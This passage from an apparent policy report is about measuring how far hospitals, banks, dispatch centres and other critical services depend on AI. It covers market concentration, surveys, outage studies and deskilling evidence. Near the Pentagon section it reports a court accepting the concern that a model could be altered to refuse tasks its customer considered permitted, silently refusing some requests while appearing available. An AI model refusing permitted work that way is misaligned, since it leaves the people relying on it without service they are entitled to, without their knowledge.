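Researchers have also tried to map the AI industry from public information. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) built *Ecosystem Graphs*, a database that links datasets, models and applications. If Microsoft's Bing search engine relies on OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, the graph has a line between them. In March 2023 it held 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, connected by 356 links. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which models derive from which among 1.86 million on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

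Such maps would help a regulator identify products that inherit a flaw from the same underlying model. However, they do not show which hospitals or banks use those products, and they largely omit closed models. When Stanford researchers scored ten major developers on transparency in 2023, none disclosed much about how many people used its main model or in which sectors.

### Concentration behind the vendors

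The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose five vendors sell software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and each checks 20% of a country's prescriptions. The index by vendor is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If four of the vendors run on one company's model and the fifth runs on another's, the first company's share is 80%, and the index by model company is 80² + 20² = 6,800.

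Some vendors may not answer the regulator. If two vendors use model company X, one uses model company Y and two refuse to answer, the regulator can still report the index as a range.

| What the regulator assumes | Shares by model company | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor is independent | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 2,000 |
| The two silent vendors use two further companies | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 2,800 |
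| The two silent vendors also use X | 80, 20 | 6,800 |

The width of the range shows how much the missing answers matter. If the vendors that did not answer each handled 1% of prescriptions, the regulator would not need to follow up with them.

Real figures are usually too coarse for this calculation. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in the 2026 UK survey. The index would be lowest if the three were equal in size, so it is at least 3 × 26.3², or about 2,080. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) puts the equivalent share in 2024 at 73% for cloud and 44% for models. These are shares of relationships, so a trial contract counts as much as one for a payment system.

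Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183%, so the average firm used almost two of the four. A regulator can't put them into the index because they overlap. They also don't show that firms have backups, since a bank might use one company's model for fraud screening and another's for writing code.

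The index also doesn't measure fallback. If model company X failed, the country would lose a share of its prescription checks equal to X's share multiplied by the average dependence of the pharmacies that use it. The loss would be 80% × 5% = 4% if pharmacists could do 95% of the checks themselves, and the index would be 6,800. If they could do only 40%, the index would be the same but the loss would be 80% × 60% = 48%.

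### What CrowdStrike's failure showed about market share

A supplier with a small market share can also do great damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches for attacks on Windows computers. The update made the software look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't restart, and staff often had to repair them one by one.

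Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty Falcon update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But airlines cancelled thousands of flights, emergency call lines failed in several US states and many family doctors in England lost access to their records system. Large organisations that provide essential services were the most likely to buy this kind of security software, and they had installed it on the machines that ran those services. Falcon also ran deep inside the operating system, so when it failed, the whole computer crashed.

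In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully and colleagues (2025) used internet scans to measure the outage's effect on US hospitals. Of 2,232 hospitals with usable data, 759 (34%) had at least one disrupted online service. Some of the disruptions may have had other causes, because the researchers couldn't see which hospitals ran CrowdStrike's Falcon software and a separate Microsoft cloud outage had begun the evening before. Still, a regulator who had looked only at the share of Windows machines affected would have expected far less disruption.

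For AI, the equivalent mistake would be to rank model companies by their share of tokens or customers. A small company would rank near the bottom even if its model matched addresses for most of a country's dispatch centres. The effect of a failure also depends on where the model sits in the dispatch process. If the software waits for the model before showing a call to anyone, a model failure stops every call, but if it shows the raw address after two seconds, the failure is only an inconvenience.

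CrowdStrike isn't on the EU or UK list of critical providers. A-Team Insight contrasts the 19 companies on the EU's list with unlisted providers that have had disruptive incidents. The EU's first yearly report on incidents under DORA attributes about a third of them to third parties. Mitratech, which sells compliance software, says in its blog post *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* that one supplier's failure can set off reports at dozens of firms. Incident reports come late, but they can identify a shared supplier that every register missed.

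### Whether shared models make the same mistakes

The monoculture effect that Hacker and colleagues describe covers wrong answers as well as outages. Other researchers have measured how often models fail together.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial AI services for text, images and speech. It repeatedly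 found cases that every available service got wrong, and improvements to individual services rarely helped with those cases.

There is weaker evidence that sharing a model itself causes systems to fail together. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. Two products built on one model may therefore make rather different mistakes if their vendors give it different instructions and drug databases. Any two good models will also fail together on questions that are hard or have a wrong answer in the official key.

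Even moderate overlap in errors would matter for a service that uses one model to check another. Suppose two models each miss 5% of dangerous prescriptions. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of dangerous prescriptions get past both. If the second model misses 40% of the cases that the first one missed, 2% get past both. In the second case, a hospital that assumed independence would underestimate this share by a factor of eight.

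A regulator could measure the overlap by sending the same thousand test prescriptions to all five vendors. If each vendor missed 5% independently, all five would miss the same prescription about once in three million. Fifteen such prescriptions in the thousand would mean that changing vendors doesn't protect patients with prescriptions like these. To test whether the shared model is the cause, the regulator could compare the four vendors that run on X with the fifth. If the four miss the same prescriptions and the fifth catches them, the model is the likely cause, and at least one alternative exists. If all five miss the same ones, the prescriptions are probably hard for current models, and only a pharmacist or a different kind of check would catch them.

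## Surveying firms and public bodies

A regulator has to ask pharmacies whether their pharmacists could still check every prescription themselves. A provider's logs might show that a hospital pharmacy sent 3,000 requests to a model in a day, but not that 400 of these were dose checks for children, that the pharmacy can't release those medicines unchecked, or that the only staff member who remembers the old method works one day a week. In a survey, the regulator can ask what the AI is for, how important it is and whether there is a backup.

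Most surveys ask only whether an organisation uses AI at all. Even on that question, recent results run from about 20% to almost 90%.

### National surveys of firms and workers

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of firms said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed puts the share at just over 21% for the second quarter. By August, it ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*.

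Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, shows firms with at least ten employees a list of technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, and counts those that use at least one. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks about AI in a voluntary business survey, and the UK government also runs a telephone survey. In the second round of the telephone survey, reported in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers reached 3,503 businesses between January and April. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that AI use among UK businesses rose from 16% to 32% in a year, according to government survey data.

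Other researchers survey individuals. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Gallup asks a large panel of American workers every quarter how often they use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, cited in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), asks Americans whether they use generative AI for work. The highest estimate comes from a survey by the accounting software company Intuit, described in Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026).

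| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Firms | Any business function, past two weeks | Just over 21%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Eurostat | Firms with ten or more employees | At least one listed technology | 20%, 2025 |
| Office for National Statistics | UK firms | Current use | 23%, September 2025 |
| UK government data | UK firms | Current use | 32%, reported November 2026 |
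| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Active use by the firm | 69%, published early 2026 |
| Gallup | US workers | At least sometimes during the year | About 45%, late 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US individuals | Generative AI for work | 41%, November 2025 |
| Intuit | British small businesses | Regular use | 88%, reported November 2026 |

### Why the results disagree

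Estimates of AI use are higher when firms are weighted by employment, because large firms tend to adopt AI sooner. Brookings cites a Census survey of 850,000 US firms in which fewer than 6% regularly used AI in 2018, or 18% when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

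These pairs of figures also show how large the AI users are. If a is the share of firms that use AI and w is the same share weighted by employment, the average user has

k = [w ÷ (1 − w)] ÷ [a ÷ (1 − a)]

times as many employees as the average non-user. For 2018, k is at least 3.4, and for the winter of 2025–26 it is about 2.1. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI has spread towards smaller firms.

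For a critical function, the regulator should weight survey responses by how much of the service each organisation provides. Suppose 3 of a country's 20 ambulance dispatch centres use AI. That is 15% of centres, but if they serve the biggest cities, they might handle 45% of emergency calls.

The employment-weighted figure also hints at AI use that managers don't know about. Even if every employee of every AI-using firm used AI, they would make up only 32% of the workforce in the Census survey. Yet in the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions and from people outside the Census survey, such as government employees. The rest may well be staff whose managers answered "no".

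The wording of a survey question can matter as much as who answers it. The Census Bureau used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks like drafting emails, as Morris County EDC's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains. On 17 November 2025 it began asking about "any business function". A Federal Reserve (2026) note implies that about 9% of firms were using AI in June 2025 under the old wording, half the 18% recorded in December under the new wording. According to Allen, adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September. At that pace, the June figure of 9% would have risen to about 12% by December, so the new wording probably accounts for about six of the nine extra percentage points. Poleg sensibly plots the two wordings as separate series. A regulator who joined them would have seen use double in six months and might have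 raised a false alarm.

Survey answers also depend on the reference period. Brookings reports that nearly 26% of Gallup's respondents used AI daily or frequently during the week in late 2025, and another 19% used it at least sometimes during the year. The Census question covers two weeks, which is reasonable for office work but too short to capture emergency use. A flood agency that runs an AI forecast on ten days a year would usually answer "no", even though losing the forecast on those days could kill people.

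Differences in sampling probably explain most of the gap between Intuit's 88% and the government's 32%. Both figures describe the same country in the same year, and in a random sample of 3,500 firms, chance alone would rarely shift a result by more than two points. Intuit surveyed only small businesses, which should have lowered its figure because small businesses elsewhere use AI less than large ones do, so its respondents are probably unusually keen on software.

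Yotzov and colleagues show that all of these percentages are poor measures of dependence. In their survey, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. If a firm has neither cut staff nor raised output, the people who used to do the work are probably still there and could resume it. This is reassuring about the average firm, but the tenth that reported an effect could include a critical firm, such as a payment processor.

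The general surveys offer one kind of early warning, because firms can apparently predict AI adoption about six months ahead. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' six-month AI plans in the Census survey with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by over a quarter, but it rose by only 14%. The forecast was much better by late 2025, when over 20% expected to use AI and just over 21% did so two quarters later. The totals can be right even when many individual firms are wrong, because the errors cancel out. Still, a regulator could ask firms in the same way whether they plan to retire a manual procedure.

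### The Bank of England and FCA surveys

The UK's financial regulators ask firms about their use of AI, who supplies it and how important it is. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran the first of their four surveys in 2019, and the last three show a steady move towards AI bought from outside suppliers.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
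| AI uses that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| AI uses that firms rated highly material | | 16% | 7% |

The biggest change between 2022 and 2024 was in the supply of models, where the three leading companies' share of all mentions by firms rose from 18% to 44%, according to the Bank of England. The three leading data providers' share rose from 25% to 33%. The regulators asked each firm to name only its top three providers, so a fourth supplier behind one of its important functions would not appear in the results.

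The share of AI uses that were highly material fell from 16% to 7%, but the number of such uses rose, as Wraight notes, so the total must have more than doubled. If firms had reported 1,000 uses in 2024 and 2,500 in 2026, for example, the highly material ones would have gone from 160 to 175. Firms have presumably added many minor tools. A regulator who followed only the percentage would have wrongly concluded that AI was becoming less important to finance.

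Some of the rise may reflect a change in which firms answered. DIGIT reports that the 2024 results cover 118 firms and the 2026 results cover 196, of which only 105 completed the full survey. The regulators warn against comparing the two years directly. They could fix this with little extra work by also publishing the change among firms that answered both times.

In 2024 the regulators defined the materiality rating by factors such as the value or number of customers a model affects, its importance to decisions, and its possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. None of these measures how long the firm could manage without the system. A model that prices £10 billion of loans is highly material even if staff could price them from a spreadsheet the same afternoon. The rating also does not show how many of the highly material uses had a backup.

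The 2026 round added detailed questions about agents. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had some that act within predefined rules, and 2% had broadly autonomous ones. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. The 2% represents about two firms, so its importance depends on which firms they are. It is not comparable with the 2% that the regulators reported for fully autonomous decision-making in 2024, which was a share of AI uses rather than of firms.

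Firms expect their exposure to grow. In 2026, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to rate them that way within one to three years. These answers are only opinions about the sector as a whole.

Supervisors may depend on the same AI models as the firms they oversee. Cambridge Judge Business School found that OpenAI's models were the most popular among both the financial regulators and the firms it surveyed, with 48% of the regulators using them. If those models failed, some supervisors could lose part of their own software just as they needed to find out which banks were in trouble.

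### Hospitals, power companies and public offices

General business surveys leave out many critical functions. Eurostat's survey excludes banks, hospitals and public administration, and the one run by the Office for National Statistics excludes finance, government and publicly run health care.

For US hospitals, the best regular source is the American Hospital Association's annual survey on information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), published by the federal health IT agency, uses the survey's results to show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Such software estimates, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate. The survey already covers the software's supplier and its purpose, separating clinical uses from billing and scheduling. Adding a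 question about what a ward does when the prediction doesn't arrive would start to measure dependence.

The UK's National Audit Office surveyed government bodies in autumn 2023 for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). Of the 87 that answered, 37% had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes. Bright and colleagues (2024) surveyed 938 people working in education, health, social work and emergency services for *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector*. Of these, 45% knew of generative AI use in their area of work and 22% used it themselves. Both surveys are too old to show current levels of use, but they are still a useful model because asking organisations and asking their staff reveal different kinds of use.

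Eurostat includes electricity and gas companies, but it counts a supplier that uses AI to answer questions about bills the same as one that uses AI to balance the grid.

None of these surveys gives separate figures for emergency dispatch, grid control, water treatment or benefit payments. A bigger sample wouldn't help much. A statistics office that interviews one organisation in 400 at random has only about a 5% chance of reaching any of a country's 20 dispatch centres. When only a few organisations provide a function, the regulator has to survey all of them.

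### A questionnaire that measures dependence

A regulator could send a short questionnaire about each critical function, such as ambulance dispatch, to whoever runs it day to day. The head of IT may know which software the function uses but not what happens on the night shift when it fails. Seven questions would cover most of what matters:

1. Does any software in this function use AI, including software you bought? Answer yes, no or don't know.
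2. If all of that AI stopped at your busiest time of the week, which services would stop or slow down, and how soon would the public notice?
3. What share of normal output could you deliver one hour, one day and one month later?
4. How many people have done this work without AI in the past six months, and how much can each of them do in a day?
5. How many of those people were on duty last Sunday night?
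6. When did you last run this function without AI, for how long, and what share of normal output did you reach?
7. In the next six months, do you plan to remove a manual procedure or a backup system, or to reduce the number of people who can do the work by hand?

In the third question, respondents state their fallback capacity at three points in time. A benefits office with two days of approved payments in the queue might lose no output on the first day of an outage and most of it on the third.

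The fourth question checks the answer to the third. Suppose a benefits office normally decides 1,000 claims a day, and its manager says it could still decide 80% of them without AI for a month. But only 12 people have decided claims by hand recently, at about 25 a day each. Together they could decide 300 a day, so fallback capacity is nearer 30% and dependence is nearer 70%, not 20%. The manager may have a good explanation, such as retired staff who have agreed to return. Otherwise, the regulator should use the 30% capacity figure until the office has tested how many claims it can decide without AI.

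The last question should give the earliest warning, since it concerns a loss of capacity that hasn't happened yet. The sixth may be the most informative, and "never" is a valid answer to it.

The regulator should test the survey's wording before sending it out. The UK government's adoption survey went through cognitive testing, in which researchers check how people understand the questions, and then a pilot. Testing the questions on ten control-room managers would probably be enough to reveal a problem such as half of them not counting address matching as AI. Interviewers for the UK survey also held 50 longer follow-up conversations. In a survey about dependence, the best organisations to follow up with are those that answer "don't know" to the first question.

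### Errors in the answers

Managers can give wrong answers about their own organisation without meaning to. Many have never seen the service run without AI, so they can only guess how it would. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Questions about dates and numbers of people get more reliable answers than requests for a rating, because managers can look up the answers and inspectors can check them against the rota.

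A voluntary survey has a further problem, because the organisations that don't answer may be the ones in the worst position. The possible error is easy to calculate. If a share r of organisations respond and a share p of those say they have no backup, the true share lies between

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

If 60 of 200 hospitals respond and 10% of those have no backup, the true figure for all 200 could be anywhere from 3% to 73%. If 190 respond with the same result, the range is 9.5% to 14.5%. The extremes are unlikely, but a regulator can't rule them out from the survey alone. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the Bank of England and FCA survey is voluntary. Most of the exercises that authorities described to the Financial Stability Board are also voluntary. Voluntary responses are tolerable for a national picture of adoption, but for a dozen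 critical functions the regulator should make answers compulsory and keep the form short enough that this is not a burden.

Managers also can't report AI use they don't know about. A nurse may paste handover notes into a chatbot on a personal phone to save half an hour, and if the whole ward does this, the handover can come to depend on a service the hospital never bought. An anonymous version of the questionnaire for staff would reveal some of this use, if nobody gets into trouble for answering. Staff can't replace managers as a source, though. In autumn 2025, 23% of American employees told Gallup they didn't know whether their employer had adopted AI, and staff who use bought-in software every day may not know that it contains an AI model.

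Survey results also arrive late. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), the bureau began asking its extra questions about AI on 17 November 2025 and released the answers on 7 May 2026, when the first were nearly six months old. The UK government's telephone interviews began on 7 January, and the results came out on 29 October in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). The Bank of England and FCA were faster. Their responses were due by 31 July and they published the results on 26 October, but their previous survey was two years earlier. If they keep to that interval, the next figures will come out in late 2028.

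Much of this delay comes from preparing a publication, which a regulator can avoid by reading the forms as they arrive. With 240 hospitals, it could send the questionnaire to 20 a month, so that it always has recent answers and no hospital fills in the form more than once a year. With 20 dispatch centres, it could survey all of them every quarter. Between rounds, each centre could be required to tell the regulator when any shift has fewer than an agreed minimum number of people who can work without the software.

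## Testing what happens when AI is withdrawn

When a dispatch centre's AI stops working, a regulator can see from the centre's records how many calls the shift answered, how late it answered them, and how long it kept going. Interruptions are the most direct evidence of dependence because they let the regulator observe fallback capacity rather than estimate it from token counts, supplier registers and questionnaires. However, a three-hour outage only shows what happens in the first three hours.

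### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Researchers treat outages as natural experiments because they take a service away from people for reasons unrelated to what those people were doing. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used this method in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* to test whether investors rely on ChatGPT. They identified eight major outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to about four hours, and measured how share trading changed.

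Trading volume fell, but two articles from the researchers' university disagree about how much. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* gives a drop of roughly 10% of average volume, while Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* gives roughly 6%. Either is a large effect for a tool that had been public for less than a year.

Return variance (how much prices jump around) and short-run price impact (how far a trade moves the price) also declined, as one would expect if the missing trades came from people acting on fresh information. In their 2024 working paper, Cheng and colleagues also reported narrower bid-ask spreads, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention spreads, so that result deserves less weight.

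There is fairly good evidence that the outages caused the drop in trading. They came on different days and at different hours, so regular market patterns are an unlikely explanation. The researchers also checked the news for other services that failed at the same time. Trading volume didn't fall noticeably until about 30 minutes into an outage, which is consistent with people using ChatGPT to read and think rather than to place orders. The effect was also stronger for companies with news that day.

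But the estimate is based on about 16 hours of trading, and some outages have causes that could affect markets directly. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of AI outages in 2025 and 2026, traces 27% of the outages with a stated cause to underlying cloud services. A cloud failure might also slow down brokers, and a news search would miss a small failure.

Later studies report similar effects. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* examined 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and found that private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, with no significant change in a placebo test. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* reports signs that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages.

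The investors did not depend much on ChatGPT. They could still sell shares during an outage, and an investor who waits two hours usually loses little. The studies show that many investors used ChatGPT in ways that affected their decisions, which a token count could not have shown, but a regulator of stock exchanges would have no reason to intervene.

A longer withdrawal began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and the service stayed unavailable there for about four weeks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of the Italian firms most exposed to the technology lagged those of less exposed firms by about 9%, and that spreads widened. Investors knew that an outage would end the same day, but nobody knew when the ban would end. The 9% therefore reflects what investors feared the firms would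 lose, and the firms' actual loss of output may have been much smaller.

### Writing software and running it

Wu's study separates using AI to write trading programs from using it to make trades, which a usage survey would lump together. He looked at automated trading programs, or bots, on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when an operator releases a new bot and every trade the bot makes. Some of these bots profit from price differences between exchanges. An AI outage should delay new bots if their operators rely on AI to write code, and it should also slow trading if the bots themselves consult an AI model.

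Only the release of new bots slowed. The estimates below are for an eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic.

| | Operators releasing a new bot, compared with normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Over the four days, releases fell by about 15%, less than half the first day's drop, because operators caught up on some of the work. Measuring only the first day would have overstated the lasting loss. The bots already running made 99% of their usual price-difference trades during outage hours across all providers. Wu attributes this to response time, since a cloud model takes several seconds to answer and a successful bot has to decide in milliseconds.

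Operators' releases of other kinds of software barely changed, so a general internet failure is an unlikely cause. The evidence still has gaps. Wu has to infer who uses AI because a blockchain doesn't record it. On Base, a second blockchain, hourly releases of new bots didn't fall when he counted outages at all providers together. One type of trade, the forced sale of borrowers' collateral, fell by half or more during outages, and he couldn't establish why.

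The distinction also matters outside trading. A bank's payment system may contain no AI, while the engineers who maintain it use AI to write every security patch. Payments would continue during an AI outage, but a patch that normally takes a day might take three. A regulator should therefore ask separately how far running a service depends on AI and how far repairing it does.

Evidence on programmers also shows how quickly people adapt. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied GitHub users during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. In an early paper covering about 8,000 users, output in Italy fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around internet restrictions. Their later study of 36,000 users, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises, found no overall change among experienced developers apart from minor slowdowns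 in simple tasks such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Models were much weaker then, so neither result is a good guide to what a ban would do today.

The evidence from customer service is more encouraging. Wu reports that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. That can only happen if a person reads the suggestions, so a support centre whose AI agent closes tickets by itself shouldn't expect the same benefit.

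### How often AI services fail

Regulators rarely have to wait long for an outage. Wu's registry contains 5,868 incidents at 30 companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 were disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected developers using models from 17 AI companies. OpenAI had 175, averaging about five hours, and Anthropic had 303, averaging just under three. At least one of the 17 companies had such a disruption in about 14% of hours. Many of these disruptions affected only part of a service.

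A dispatch centre that logs its calls could use these incidents without running an experiment. It would compare its output during an outage with its output in the same hours on nearby days and on the same weekday in earlier weeks, as Wu did for trading. The main obstacle is knowing which incidents involved AI. Many financial authorities already collect reports of operational failures, but the Financial Stability Board notes that AI-related events can be hard to pick out of them. AI companies' status reports are little help, since 95% of them give no root cause.

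On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same morning. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time, and more errors followed later. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours, and their owner confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected other companies renting capacity there. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counted over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from US users, but complaint counts are a better measure of consumer frustration than of damage to hospitals.

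Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown from the failure of one AI tool is "unwarranted because competing tools are available". This is probably right for big investment firms that already pay for several tools, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A firm that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as its backup could have lost both on 3 September. Access to rival tools may not have been enough even when only OpenAI's services were disrupted. Wu found that releases of new bots on Ethereum fell by about a third during OpenAI's outage hours, in years when several other companies sold coding tools.

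### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

A customer who has to drop a supplier needs a replacement, unlike one who can wait for an outage to end. The largest public case began in February 2026, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to back down over concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

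The Defense Department had to remove Claude from its systems, some of them classified, and contractors had to stop using it in their work for the department. Trump allowed six months for this. Within about a day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks.

Two courts then reached different conclusions about the designation, each considering a different legal basis. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. Her order blocked the wider campaign, in which the government had told all federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and barred military contractors from unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to choose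 another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could go on removing Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Finding another supplier to replace Claude took a day, but removing Claude was apparently still under way almost seven months after the order. That was past the original deadline, although the lawsuits may have slowed the work. Neither figure measures how long each task ran below an acceptable level, which is what a regulator needs to know. The replacement may have been doing most of the work long before technicians deleted the last copy of Claude. The Pentagon apparently hasn't published figures on this, and for classified work it probably won't. A civilian regulator could require any hospital or bank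 that changes its AI supplier to report the date of the decision, the date the replacement reached normal output, and any tasks that the organisation gave up on.

The appeals court's reasoning also suggests a type of withdrawal that outage logs would not record, in which a model stays online but refuses certain tasks. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse tasks the department considered permitted under its contract. A status page could show a model as fully available while it refused 5% of requests, even if those were the requests that mattered most to a service.

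### Whether people lose the skill

When AI is withdrawn, staff can take over only if they can still do the work without it. The most widely discussed evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 procedures, enough that the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

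Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as a reason for more research rather than as an established effect. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The choice of which patients to examine with AI also wasn't random, so those examined without it in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took thousands of procedures to build. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's highlight, a habit they could perhaps drop within days.

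A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
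| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Once it was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, returned to about the same level as before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed in any phase.

The Norwegian study is better suited to this question because it follows the same doctors through a real withdrawal, but it doesn't fully settle it. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. Most doctors had used the AI for only about a hundred to a few hundred procedures, far fewer than they would in five years of routine use.

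A hospital could get a clearer answer by picking AI-free days at random for each doctor and comparing detection on those days over several years. These days would also keep the doctors in practice. Colonoscopy is a mild case of dependence on AI, because the doctor still holds the instrument and looks at every image. Dispatchers who joined after their centre retired its manual procedure have no manual skill to lose, and a study that tracked only staff employed before the change would not include them.

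### Calculating the unmet service

Skilled staff are little help in an AI outage if there are too few of them. Suppose a centre handles 1,000 requests an hour, 700 through AI and 300 through staff. If the AI stops, staff can absorb 250 of the 700, which leaves 450 requests an hour unmet. The centre then cuts staff, and those who remain can still handle the usual 300 but can absorb only 100 more. An outage now leaves 600 requests an hour unmet.

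| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Handled through AI | 700 | 700 |
| Extra requests staff can absorb | 250 | 100 |
| Unmet requests per hour | 450 | 600 |
| Fallback capacity | 55% | 40% |
| Dependence | 45% | 60% |

Dependence has risen by a third, although AI volume hasn't changed. The rise would have been visible in the staff rota on the day the cuts took effect.

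With a backup AI service, the calculation becomes

unmet = A − S − B

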